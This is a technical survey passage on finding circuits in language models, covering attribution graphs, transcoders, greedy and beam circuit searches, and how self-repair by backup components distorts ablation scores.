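
To compare features with neurons, the researchers ranked both by how much their activations varied across the prompts, kept the top k in MLP 10 and set the rest to zero. Features performed better than neurons for k below 24. Performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature, which raised the logits of all years about equally. Even the complete transcoder didn't match the original model's performance. A few features can therefore approximate what MLP 10 does on this task.

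### Calculating every connection before pruning

Ameisen and colleagues applied a similar calculation to an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A single feature can therefore represent a signal that many layers repeat or strengthen. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version needed only features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but it may hide steps the model takes.

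Replacing all the MLPs with a transcoder gives a replacement model. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make three changes to it:

- They hold every attention weight at its value in the original model.
- They hold the factors that rescale the stream at their original values too.
- At each MLP they add an error node, which supplies the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction.

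On this prompt, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model. Each feature's total, before its activation function, is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error nodes. One backward pass from a target feature computes all of these contributions. Because everything nonlinear between two features is fixed, the contributions are exact direct effects, unlike the gradients in edge attribution patching, but they are exact only for the replacement model.

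Repeating this for every active feature and the likely next tokens fills in a matrix of connections, called an attribution graph. Each connection adds up all routes through attention heads, so unlike in Dunefsky and colleagues' graphs, the heads don't appear as separate nodes.

A typical graph has far too many nodes to read. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each connection and rescale the connections into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other node, through paths of any length, is

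B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^−1 − I

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose 60% of the input to an output token comes from feature P and 40% from feature Q, and half of P's own input comes from Q. Q's influence on the output is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, which is higher than P's influence of 0.6. Because the values are absolute, a feature that pushes against the answer can also rank highly.

By default, the pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence on the output, then the connections that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes about nine in ten nodes. For a prompt about a fictional acronym, the choice of threshold had a large effect:

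| Share of influence kept when pruning nodes | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score here measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from other nodes in the graph rather than from errors or pruned nodes. This differs from another use of "completeness", which means that a circuit includes backup components.

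### When the tool grows the graph

For long prompts, calculating every connection takes too much time and memory, so Ameisen and colleagues describe a version that builds the graph gradually. It starts from the output and expands nodes by calculating their incoming connections. At each step, it uses the connections found so far to estimate every node's influence on the output, then expands the k most influential nodes that remain. It stops at a target number of nodes. Unexpanded nodes count as errors because their inputs are unknown.

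This search is greedy, but unlike a search based on fixed edge scores, it updates its ranking as it goes. It can still underestimate a feature that feeds many minor features, because each minor feature may rank too low to be expanded, and the search then misses its connection to the shared source.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present *circuit-tracer*, an open-source program that implements Ameisen and colleagues' method. The number of active features grows with the length of the prompt, so the program lets users limit how many feature nodes it traces backward from. The documentation for version 0.5.0 gives a default limit of 7,500. A full matrix of connections between that many features has about 56 million entries.

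With 100 active features per token, the program would reach the limit at 75 tokens. It can calculate the whole graph for shorter prompts and then prune it, but for longer ones, the order in which it expands features determines which parts of the graph it explores. Neither the paper nor the documentation specifies this order. Since the program implements Ameisen and colleagues' algorithm, it probably also expands the most influential features first. If so, it analyzes the whole network on short prompts but builds the graph up step by step on long ones.

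The program then prunes with the same default thresholds as Ameisen and colleagues. Unexplored features can affect the pruning too, because their unknown inputs make the influence scores of earlier features less accurate.

### Scoring all features without tracing paths

Sparse feature circuits, an earlier method by Marks and colleagues, scores features directly. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* describes the steps. The method places SAEs at every MLP, attention layer and residual stream layer, estimates each feature's effect with integrated gradients, and keeps the features whose effects are above a threshold. It scores the whole network, using learned features instead of heads and layers. It needs three SAEs per layer, which together often have more parameters than the model.

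The method also scores each feature independently, so it has the usual difficulty with features that act together. Connections between SAE features pass through the original MLPs, and Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues argue that transcoders give more accurate values for these connections. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combines SAEs and transcoders to avoid estimating effects through the MLPs. Its method can explain either the model's output or a feature inside the model.

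### How closely the replacement matches the model

The local replacement model reproduces the original output by construction, because error nodes fill in whatever the transcoder missed, so the match is not evidence for the circuit. A stricter test runs the replacement model without error nodes. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that it predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. They excluded easy cases by choosing tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

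Error nodes show where the explanation fails on a particular prompt. They contribute to later features but have no inputs of their own, so a trace stops when it reaches one. With a cross-layer transcoder, 61% of the influence on the output for one prompt traced back to the prompt's words, compared with 37% with ordinary transcoders. The rest came from error nodes. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request written in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes at those words were errors, so the graph couldn't show what had activated the features behind the refusal.

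Interventions on the original model test whether it uses the features as the graph suggests. On "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had one set of paths for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The size was still roughly right but the last digit was wrong, as one would expect if the two sets of paths are separate. It may be a coincidence that 8 is also the last digit of 9 + 9, because suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 would give a last digit of 2.

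Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues tested a two-step answer in Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google. For "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph contained features for Texas. They multiplied these by −4 and set features for California to ten times the activation they had on a prompt about Oakland. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%. This is good evidence that the model identifies the state before the capital.

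Such large multipliers are common because setting a feature to zero often isn't enough to change the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism. Like zero ablation, extreme values can put the model in unrealistic states, so a successful intervention may exaggerate a feature's normal role.

Some connections in the graph are also almost certain to pass this test because, with attention weights fixed, the same weights used to draw a connection determine the direct effect of changing one feature on the next. It is more informative to test whether the effect continues as predicted through further features to the output. Ameisen and colleagues ablated features on 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between a feature's influence in the graph and the size of the effect on later features.

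They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore better evidence for short steps than for the exact strength of a long path.

### Why attention looked where it did

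Like information flow routes, these methods fix the attention weights, so they show what information a head moved but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph traces the answer back to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". Wang and colleagues found this kind of step in name completion by patching the queries and keys of individual heads.

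The graph for a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended has the same problem. It shows that the model answered "B" because of a feature at option B, but not how it identified 1945 as correct. The researchers later found features that seemed to mark the correct answer, and interventions showed that these mattered. An intervention that keeps attention fixed can't reveal this kind of omission, because it blocks any effect that works by changing the attention weights.

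Inactive features are also missing from the graph. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which features for familiar people can suppress. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher needs to know that the "can't answer" features are off. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin". Without such a comparison, a researcher would have to search millions of inactive features.

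Learned features can also be too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", and no single feature for that word was active on all of them. They work around this by grouping similar features by hand, which takes time and judgement. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* quotes an estimate that an experienced user needs about two hours to analyse one prompt.

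### Pruning earlier and tracing attention

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) try to reduce this work in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* by selecting the cross-layer transcoder features that matter for a behaviour before interpreting any of them. Earlier pipelines often spent much of their effort on features unrelated to the behaviour. Pruning first should save work, but any feature that the pruning scores miss is never interpreted.

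*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* questions whether learned features are necessary, arguing that circuits can be small even when their components are ordinary neurons. Ameisen and colleagues also expect neuron-based graphs to be useful, although their transcoders did better than neurons on every measure they compared. Neurons are already part of the original model, so graphs built from them need neither a replacement model nor error nodes.

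To explain attention, the graph must include its causes. The query and the key that set an attention weight are each a sum of contributions from features, so the match between them is a sum of contributions from pairs of features. In the "Aunt Sally" example, an important pair might be a feature for "Aunt" at the current token and a feature at "Sally" indicating that the previous token was "Aunt". If 100 features are active at each token, however, there are 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of positions. *Tracing Attention Computation* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), an update on the Transformer Circuits Thread website, introduced a way to break down attention.

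OpenMOSS, the Fudan University group behind Ge and colleagues' method, has extended the idea to "complete replacement models", which use transcoders for the MLPs and low-rank sparse attention (LORSA) components for the attention layers. In 2026, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring learned features, began offering such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Users can see which single features and which pairs of query and key features contributed most to where each attention component attended. To test these explanations, researchers need interventions that let the attention weights change, whereas Ameisen and colleagues kept those weights fixed when they checked their graphs.

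## Adding attention heads until the behaviour returns

Feature-tracing methods calculate contributions from a run of the full model and never run the circuit they build. A search that grows a circuit can instead run it after each addition and use the result to choose the next component. Unlike fixed scores, these results depend on what the circuit already contains. The search requires so many tests that the clearest example comes from a network with only 18 components, and studies of larger language models take shortcuts.

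### Growing a circuit for a law of physics

In *LAWFUL*, Chen and colleagues study a transformer that predicts radar measurements from motion-capture recordings of a person wearing 53 markers. Movement toward or away from a radar shifts the frequency of the reflected signal by

f = 2v / λ

where v is the speed along the line of sight and λ is the radar's wavelength. This is the Doppler law. The training data contain neither f nor v, but the network's predictions follow the law closely, and Chen and colleagues wanted to know which components are responsible. The network consists of a spatial transformer followed by a temporal one, each with eight attention heads and one MLP.

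To test the law, they multiply every marker's speed toward or away from the radar by a factor α and leave sideways motion unchanged. The frequency shift should then change by the same factor. If s(α) is the factor by which the network's prediction changes and g(α) is the factor the law predicts, the score is

agreement = 1 − [sum of (s(α) − g(α))²] / [sum of (g(α) − average g)²]

The sums cover values of α from −1.16 to 1.16, the range of speeds the radar can measure. The full network scores 0.988 out of a possible 1. A network that did not respond to the change in speed would have s(α) = 1 for every α. If the values of α are evenly spaced, it would score about −2.2, which is about 3.2 lower than the full network's score.

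To test a circuit, Chen and colleagues run the network on the original motion but give the circuit's components the values they have on the altered motion. The other components keep their original values. The search then works as follows:

1. Start with an empty circuit and a threshold τ of 0.3, which means that the circuit must recover at least 30% of the full network's agreement.
2. Test the current circuit with each remaining component added in turn.
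3. Add the component that gives the highest agreement, and repeat step 2 until the circuit reaches the threshold.
4. Go through the components added at this threshold in a random order and delete any that the circuit can lose without falling below it. Do this for eight random orders and keep the smallest result.
5. Raise τ by 0.1 and continue from the pruned circuit, stopping after 0.9.

| Threshold | Components added | Circuit size | Agreement recovered | Loss when the circuit keeps its original values |
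|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.5 | Temporal MLP, temporal heads 6 and 7 | 3 | 50% | 1.89 |
| 0.6 | Temporal head 1 | 4 | 65% | 2.43 |
| 0.7 | Spatial MLP | 5 | 76% | 3.08 |
| 0.8 | Temporal head 4 | 6 | 82% | 3.19 |
| 0.9 | Temporal heads 0 and 2, spatial head 4 | 9 | 91% | 3.50 |

The final circuit recovers 91% of the agreement with half the components. Retesting components as the circuit grows matters because a component that does badly alone can help later. On their own, temporal heads 0, 1, 2 and 4 gave losses of 4.0 to 4.5, worse than a network that ignores speed, and would have ranked near the bottom. All four helped once the temporal MLP and heads 6 and 7 were in place.

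Heads 6 and 7 probably joined the circuit early because speed is a change in position over time. The network processes the recording in overlapping windows of 256 frames. Head 6 attends mostly to the earliest frames of each window and head 7 to the latest, so together they provide the two positions to compare. Head 2 also attends mostly to early frames but joined only at the last threshold, perhaps because head 6 already provided much of the same information.

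Seven of the nine components are in the temporal transformer, but the patching method exaggerates this concentration. The temporal transformer works on the spatial one's output, so the values copied into its components already include the spatial components' work. The "Nobel Peace" example had the same problem. The temporal MLP scored by far the best on its own, with a loss of 1.30, but it depends on the heads before it. When Chen and colleagues replaced the heads' output with its average, a linear formula could extract almost no information about speed from the MLP's activations.

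The pruning step tests only the components added at the current threshold, so a component added earlier stays in the circuit even if later additions make it unnecessary. A smaller circuit could therefore exist. There are 48,620 possible circuits of nine components, few enough that checking them all might be practical.

### Checking necessity after the search

The search chooses and prunes components by sufficiency alone, meaning how much agreement returns when only the circuit receives the altered values. Chen and colleagues then check necessity by giving the altered values to everything except the circuit, which keeps its original values. If the circuit is necessary, agreement should collapse.

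Their measurements suggest a practical reason for this order. Removing any one temporal head or either MLP caused a loss of between 0.09 and 0.26, so necessity is little help in choosing the first component. The sufficiency losses for the same components ranged from 1.3 to 4.7. Necessity becomes more informative once the circuit has several components to remove together.

All the circuits passed the necessity check, but the requirement is lenient. At the 0.9 threshold, removing the circuit must cause a loss of at least 0.89, much less than the loss of about 3.2 for a network that doesn't use speed at all. Removing the nine-component circuit causes a loss of 3.50, which is above that level. With the three-component circuit removed, the loss stays below it, so the other 15 components must still respond to speed to some extent.

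Removing eight of the nine components one at a time raised the loss by about 1.4 in total, far less than removing all nine together. Backup components could explain the difference, but so could the loss itself, because it squares the errors. If two components each contribute half of a response, removing both produces twice the error of removing one, and therefore four times the loss.

As a control, Chen and colleagues copied in values from another, randomly chosen moment in the recording. The nine-component circuit's sufficiency loss rose from 0.09 to 3.05, so its success depends on receiving the right values. The necessity loss was 3.23 in the control, close to the 3.50 in the real test, as expected if the components outside the circuit carry little information about speed.

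A further test used sideways movement, which wasn't part of the search. Sideways movement shouldn't affect the Doppler shift, and the circuit barely responded to it. When the person stood still, the circuit's prediction was slightly wrong, while the predictions from the remaining components were far off. The circuit also followed the law less well than the full network when a strongly negative α reversed the direction of movement, so it may lack components that detect direction.

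### The number of tests

Choosing k components out of N this way means testing N candidates for the first place, N − 1 for the second, and so on:

tests = N + (N − 1) + … + (N − k + 1) = k(2N − k + 1) / 2

Choosing nine components out of 18 takes 9 × 28 / 2 = 126 tests, not counting pruning. Each test needs a run for every input and, in the radar study, for every value of α. Choosing 26 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small would take 3,419 tests, or 341,900 runs of the model with 100 prompts per test.

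Adding heads one at a time takes far fewer tests than trying every combination. If the circuit has k heads and the model has N, the search takes roughly k × N tests when the circuit is small, but both k and N tend to be larger in a larger model.

### Verb agreement with a fixed ranking

Africa's search of GPT-2 small needs far fewer tests because it ranks the heads once and tries them in that order. The model's task is to choose between two forms of a verb, such as "walks" and "walk" after "Alice". Africa replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with that head's output on a randomly chosen prompt, and used accuracy to judge whether adding a head improved the circuit.

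The search first found a circuit for singular names with 12 heads in seven layers. Africa then extended this base circuit separately for each harder type of sentence:

| Type of sentence | Heads in circuit | Circuit accuracy | Full model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular name ("Alice") | 12 | 65% | 70% |
| Pronoun ("She") | 22 | 57% | 88% |
| Plural ("Alice and Bob") | 23 | 53% | 88% |
| Negation ("Alice does not") | 29 | 53% | 91% |
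| Past tense | 55 | 63% | 86% |
| Opening word ("Surprisingly, Alice") | 82 | 78% | 91% |
| Irregular verb ("eats") | 97 | 82% | 93% |
| All of these combined | 125 | 80% | 100% |

Guessing between two forms would give 50%, so the base circuit keeps about three-quarters of the model's fairly small advantage over guessing. For plurals and negation, the extended circuits do little better than guessing. In the combined case, the circuit contains all but 19 of the model's heads, yet its accuracy is still 20 points lower than the model's. Africa suggests that the missing heads are mostly redundant or irrelevant, but this gap makes that hard to believe.

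The search rule could explain some of the failures, because it rejects any pair of heads that help only together, as in the AND case. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because it changes only when a head changes the model's choice. A head that moves the model closer to the right answer on every sentence, without changing any choices, would look useless.

The base circuit may also be a poor starting point for some sentences. The search chose its heads because they favour "walks" over "walk", but plurals and negation need "walk". The search can add heads that oppose the earlier ones, but it can't remove any. This doesn't explain the poor result for "She", which takes the same verb form as "Alice".

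Africa notes that the search may leave out heads that reduce the model's confidence in the right answer, like the negative name movers. The search ranks heads by the absolute size of their effect, so it would test a strong negative head early but reject it for lowering the circuit's accuracy.

Several heads, including three in the last layer, appear in every circuit, and Africa suggests that they perform the main computation for verb agreement. Their presence in every circuit is weak evidence for this, because every extension starts from the same 12 heads. Performance also dropped sharply when Africa ablated the shared heads, which is stronger evidence.

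### A head that makes the circuit look worse

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) studied how Gemma-2 9B, a Google language model, learns an unusual rule from examples. Given "1+1=3", "2+2=5" and "3+3=", the model should answer 7. They used path patching to trace backward from the answer and found 18 attention heads involved in producing it. Eight of these seem to detect that each example's answer is one higher than expected. Six, which they call function induction heads, carry the extra 1 to the new sum, and four help determine the final answer.

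They measured the logit of the off-by-one answer minus the logit of the ordinary one. The full model averaged 1.26 on off-by-one prompts and −7.17 on ordinary addition, while the circuit averaged −0.56 on off-by-one prompts. Its faithfulness is therefore

(−0.56 + 7.17) / (1.26 + 7.17) = 6.61 / 8.43 = 78%

Although 78% sounds high, the circuit still favours the ordinary answer on average. It would need about 85% to favour the off-by-one answer.

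To find what was missing, Ye and colleagues added each of the model's other 654 heads to the circuit, one at a time. Seven heads changed faithfulness by more than 1.5 percentage points:

| Head | Change when added alone to the 18-head circuit |
|---|---|
| 37.6 | +3.1 |
| 38.8 | +2.3 |
| 40.0 | +2.3 |
| 37.4 | +2.0 |
| 24.9 | +1.9 |
| 32.4 | +1.7 |
| 36.6 | −3.4 |

Adding the first six heads together raised faithfulness to 89%. Their separate gains would have brought it to 92% if they simply added up, so their effects partly overlap. Adding head 36.6 as well lowered faithfulness to 82%, a drop of about 7 points, compared with about 3.4 when it was added to the original circuit. This also changed the preferred answer, since the formula above gives a logit difference of about 0.3 at 89% and about −0.3 at 82%.

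Head 36.6 is probably part of the mechanism. It attends to the answers of earlier examples, as the function induction heads do. In the full model, replacing its direct contribution to the output with its value on ordinary addition prompts slightly weakened the off-by-one answer, so it seems to help there. Neither observation is conclusive, and the direct effect was only about 1% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt. But if the head belongs, the 25-head circuit describes the model better than the 24-head one, even though it scores lower.

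This can happen because a head's effect depends on the rest of the network. In the full model, later heads may correct or counteract its output, and its inputs may differ from those it receives in the circuit. A search that keeps only improvements would reject head 36.6 even if it became helpful after other missing heads were added.

Effects measured in the full model also predicted poorly which heads would improve the circuit. The direct effects of all seven heads on the output fell below the 2% cutoff that Ye and colleagues used in their original trace. Five of the six heads that improved the circuit had direct effects that favoured the ordinary answer in the full model.

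Testing the 654 heads is one round of a search that adds heads one at a time. Ye and colleagues didn't retest the remaining heads after each addition. Doing so would have taken another 653 tests for the second head and 652 for the third. Retesting could have shown whether head 36.6 was still harmful after each of the other six was added.

### Beam search over neurons

Greedy growth keeps only the best circuit at each step. A beam search keeps several, so a component that is second best at first can still end up in the final circuit. The number of tests rises in proportion to the number of circuits the search keeps.

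In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) used beam search on a five-layer model they had trained on children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active at each token. This sparsity pushes neurons to specialise, so a circuit made of neurons is easier to interpret than in an ordinary model. It also limits the search, since relatively few neurons are active on a short prompt.

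Researchers ranked neurons by their effect on the probability of the model's predicted word, then added them with beam search while setting all other neurons to zero. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons, including some for hunger and for verbs, restored 96% of the original probability of "eat". The search reached 95% within its limit of 50 neurons on 15 of 16 prompts, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. The circuits contain only neurons, although the model also relies on attention heads.

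Korznikov and colleagues also removed each circuit from the full model. The results varied widely:

| Predicted word | Neurons needed to restore 95% | Probability left after removing them | Neurons to remove to leave at most 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "mirror" | 3 | 91% | more than 50 |
| "read" | 10 | 60% | more than 50 |
| "eat" | 11 | 20% | 11 |
| "cry" | 15 | 1% | 3 |
| "table" | 19 | 1% | 4 |

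The percentages are relative to the full model's probability. For comparison, removing 11 random neurons had almost no effect on "eat".

The prediction of "mirror" resembles the OR case, in which a few neurons are enough to produce the word but others can also produce it. "Cry" and "table" are closer to the AND case. Removing three or four neurons prevents the prediction, but restoring it takes 15 or 19. A search that stopped as soon as it restored the prediction would return the smallest circuit for "mirror", but that circuit would also be the least complete, because it would leave out other neurons that can produce the word.

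The 91% figure understates the importance of the three "mirror" neurons. The full model gives "mirror" a probability of 99.9%, or odds of about 1,000 to 1. Removing the three neurons reduces the odds to about 9 to 1, a large change in the logits that hardly shows in the probability. The model still strongly favours "mirror" without these neurons.

Some circuits gave their target word a higher probability than the full model did. The 20-neuron circuit for "chase" gave the word 1.11 times its probability in the full model, because the net effect of the omitted neurons was to suppress it.

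### In-context learning with 79 and 189 heads

A language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. Gao and Gao (2026, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*) studied this in Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads. They labelled the example sentences in each prompt with arbitrary words, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and the model had to label a new sentence. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

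Gao and Gao began with 67 attention heads whose roles they had worked out. About 90 heads in the upper layers, which they call readers, find earlier examples that match the new sentence and copy their labels. The initial circuit included only the strongest readers. About two dozen other heads, which they call brakes, suppress the label that appeared most recently.

To find missing heads, the researchers removed individual heads from the full model and recorded the change in the margin. Two of these screens added 12 heads, bringing the total to 79. Later screens with meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", added another 110. The researchers tested the circuit after adding each group, but not after adding each head.

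For the main test, they kept only the circuit's heads at the final position of the prompt. They replaced every other head's output there with its output on another prompt that had the same pair of labels. The model ran normally at all earlier positions, so the test covers how the model retrieves a label but not how it stores the examples.

| Heads kept at the final position | Margin, labels such as "foo" | Margin, labels such as "zorp" |
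|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79-head circuit | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Random set of about 79 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| 189-head circuit | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| Random set of 189 | −0.09 | 0.16 |

Gao and Gao say the 79-head circuit keeps about 60% of the margin, although it keeps only about half for labels such as "foo". The 189-head circuit has more than twice the full model's margin, mostly because it leaves out late heads that reduce the margin. Gao and Gao describe the circuit as complete within the layers where retrieval happens, because removing the remaining heads there doesn't reduce the margin. But those heads cut the margin by about half in the full model, so a circuit without them is missing part of what the model does.

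The results depend heavily on what replaces the other heads' outputs. When the replacements were averages from ordinary text, the named circuit did no better than a random set of heads or no heads at all. In an early version of the test, Gao and Gao accidentally used replacement outputs from the same sentences with a different pair of labels. This made the 79-head circuit seem to exceed the full model by 0.49 for labels such as "foo". After they corrected the mistake, the circuit fell short by 0.28. A search that adds heads would have the same problem at every step, because a poor replacement would distort the comparison between candidates.

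No single reader was necessary. Removing the most important one reduced the margin by 0.09, while removing 20 together reduced it by 0.74. Gao and Gao argue that the model needs many heads because none contributes more than 0.2 directly to the margin. A margin of 1.3 therefore needs at least

1.3 / 0.2 = 6.5, rounded up to 7 heads

When researchers changed the class of the new sentence, 14 heads accounted for half of the direct change in the answer, and 46 accounted for 80%.

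The limited output of each head only partly explains this. If it were the full explanation, amplifying a few heads should make up for removing the rest. Gao and Gao removed 17 of 20 readers, which lowered the margin by 0.89 for labels such as "zorp". Multiplying the outputs of the other three by four recovered only about half of the loss, and multiplying them by eight made things worse. The removed readers must therefore have carried information that the other three lacked.

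The minimum of seven heads is still far below the 79 that recover about 60% of the margin. Gao and Gao found no small set that does the task, but they chose heads mainly by removing them one at a time, which can miss heads that have backups. A search that retested every remaining head after each addition might find a smaller set. Growing a circuit to 189 of the 1,152 heads this way would take 199,962 tests, or about 29 million runs of the model with the 144 prompts Gao and Gao used in their screens.

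## Backup components and the scoring of whole sets

The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are the best-known example of self-repair, in which the rest of a network makes up for a part researchers have removed. The drop in performance then understates how much that part contributed. Two methods from autumn 2026, JuntaLearner and Matryoshka attribution, score sets of components together instead of testing each one alone.

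### How networks make up for lost parts

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 factual prompts. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation can also disrupt later layers.

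McGrath and colleagues found two reasons why a language model partly recovers when one of its attention layers is removed. A later attention layer often increased its own contribution, which they called the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suggested as the reason for backups, can't be the general explanation.

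Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that several families of models self-repair on ordinary text when a single head is removed. If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the logit rose when the head was removed.

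Perhaps 30% of this self-repair involves no backup at all. Before computing logits, a model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so dividing by the new factor S′ amplifies everything that is left. For a head with no layers after it,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

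Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the rescaling offsets more than half of the head's lost contribution.

Layers can also counteract each other when no component has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The reversal grows with the size of the earlier contribution, so removing a layer probably removes some of the correction too. This pattern can't explain the backup name movers in GPT-2, because GPT-2 doesn't show it.

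### Two stones and one bottle

Philosophers studied a similar problem long before anyone looked for circuits. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's stone arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's stone would have broken it a moment later, so removing the actual cause would not save the bottle. This is preemption, in which one cause prevents another from acting. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that backup heads are an example of preemption, and distinguishes it from overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough by themselves.

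The theory of actual causality solves the puzzle by holding part of the story fixed. The events follow two rules:

Billy's stone hits = Billy throws and Suzy's stone doesn't hit

bottle breaks = Suzy's stone hits or Billy's stone hits

Billy's stone didn't actually hit the bottle. If we keep that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw counts as a cause. The fixed fact is called a witness. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) describes the standard definition, which allows any set of variables to serve as witnesses if they keep their actual values. Finding a suitable set is very hard in general, probably harder than solving NP-complete problems.

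### Why single scores mislead

Noising and denoising measure two quantities from the study of causation. Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted one and M one or more components. Y(a, M(a′)) is the model's output on a when M has its values from a′. The natural indirect effect (NIE) and the pure indirect effect (PIE) are

NIE = Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′))

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a′))

The NIE is how much of the behaviour disappears when only M is corrupted, and the PIE is how much returns when only M is clean. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the difference between them the interaction:

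NIE = PIE + interaction

The interaction measures how much M's effect depends on the rest of the network. For component A in the earlier two-component examples, it is 0 − 1 = −1 in the OR case, 1 − 0 = 1 in the AND case and 0 when the contributions add up.

In GPT-2 small, name mover 9.9 has a PIE of 2.58 and an interaction of −2.28, which leaves an NIE of only 0.29. It ranks first of 144 heads by PIE but twelfth by NIE. Ranking by PIE also wrongly leaves eight of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads out of the top 26, because detecting a repeated name is useless when the rest of the model is processing a prompt with no repeated name.

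The backup name movers are also a mixed group. Removing the main name movers raised the NIE of head 10.2 from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from hurting the answer to helping it. Three others (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) had about the same effect with or without the main name movers, so they look more like weak name movers than backups.

Single scores don't add up to the effect of a set, either. Corrupting all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, but corrupting only the 26 heads of the circuit lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is corrupted.

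The problem is much smaller when the two prompts are nearly the same. On a verb agreement task that changes one word from singular to plural, ranking heads by NIE or PIE gave almost the same order (a correlation of 0.996). On name completion with three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51. The interaction was also close to zero in 99 of 129 small models compiled with Tracr, so success on such models is weak evidence that a method can handle backups.

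### Removing the main heads first

If researchers already know the main heads, they can remove them and score the others again. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, rank each remaining head by

size of its ablation effect without the main heads − size of its ablation effect with them

A backup scores highly because its effect grows after the removal, while a head that matters equally before and after scores zero. In GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers raised the direct contribution of the eight known backups from 0.57 to 1.68. The new score separated these backups from other heads with a ROC AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best score from the intact model. Scores that used only the model after the removal reached 0.77, so most of the improvement comes from comparing the model before and after.

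When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the AUC fell to 0.40. The method therefore depends on starting with the right heads. The evidence is also weaker beyond name completion. In 11 of 12 further tests, heads with higher scores tended to do more of the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### Holding the backups still

*Slaying the Hydra* brings witnesses into circuit search, so that nobody has to identify the main heads in advance. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues choose witnesses W from the components downstream of M and hold them at their values from the starting prompt:

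NIE with witnesses = Y(a, M(a), W(a)) − Y(a, M(a′), W(a))

The witnesses can't respond to the change in M, just as Billy's stone can't hit in the altered story. In GPT-2 small, this reverses the ranking of the two groups of heads:

| Group | NIE alone | NIE with witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Main name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

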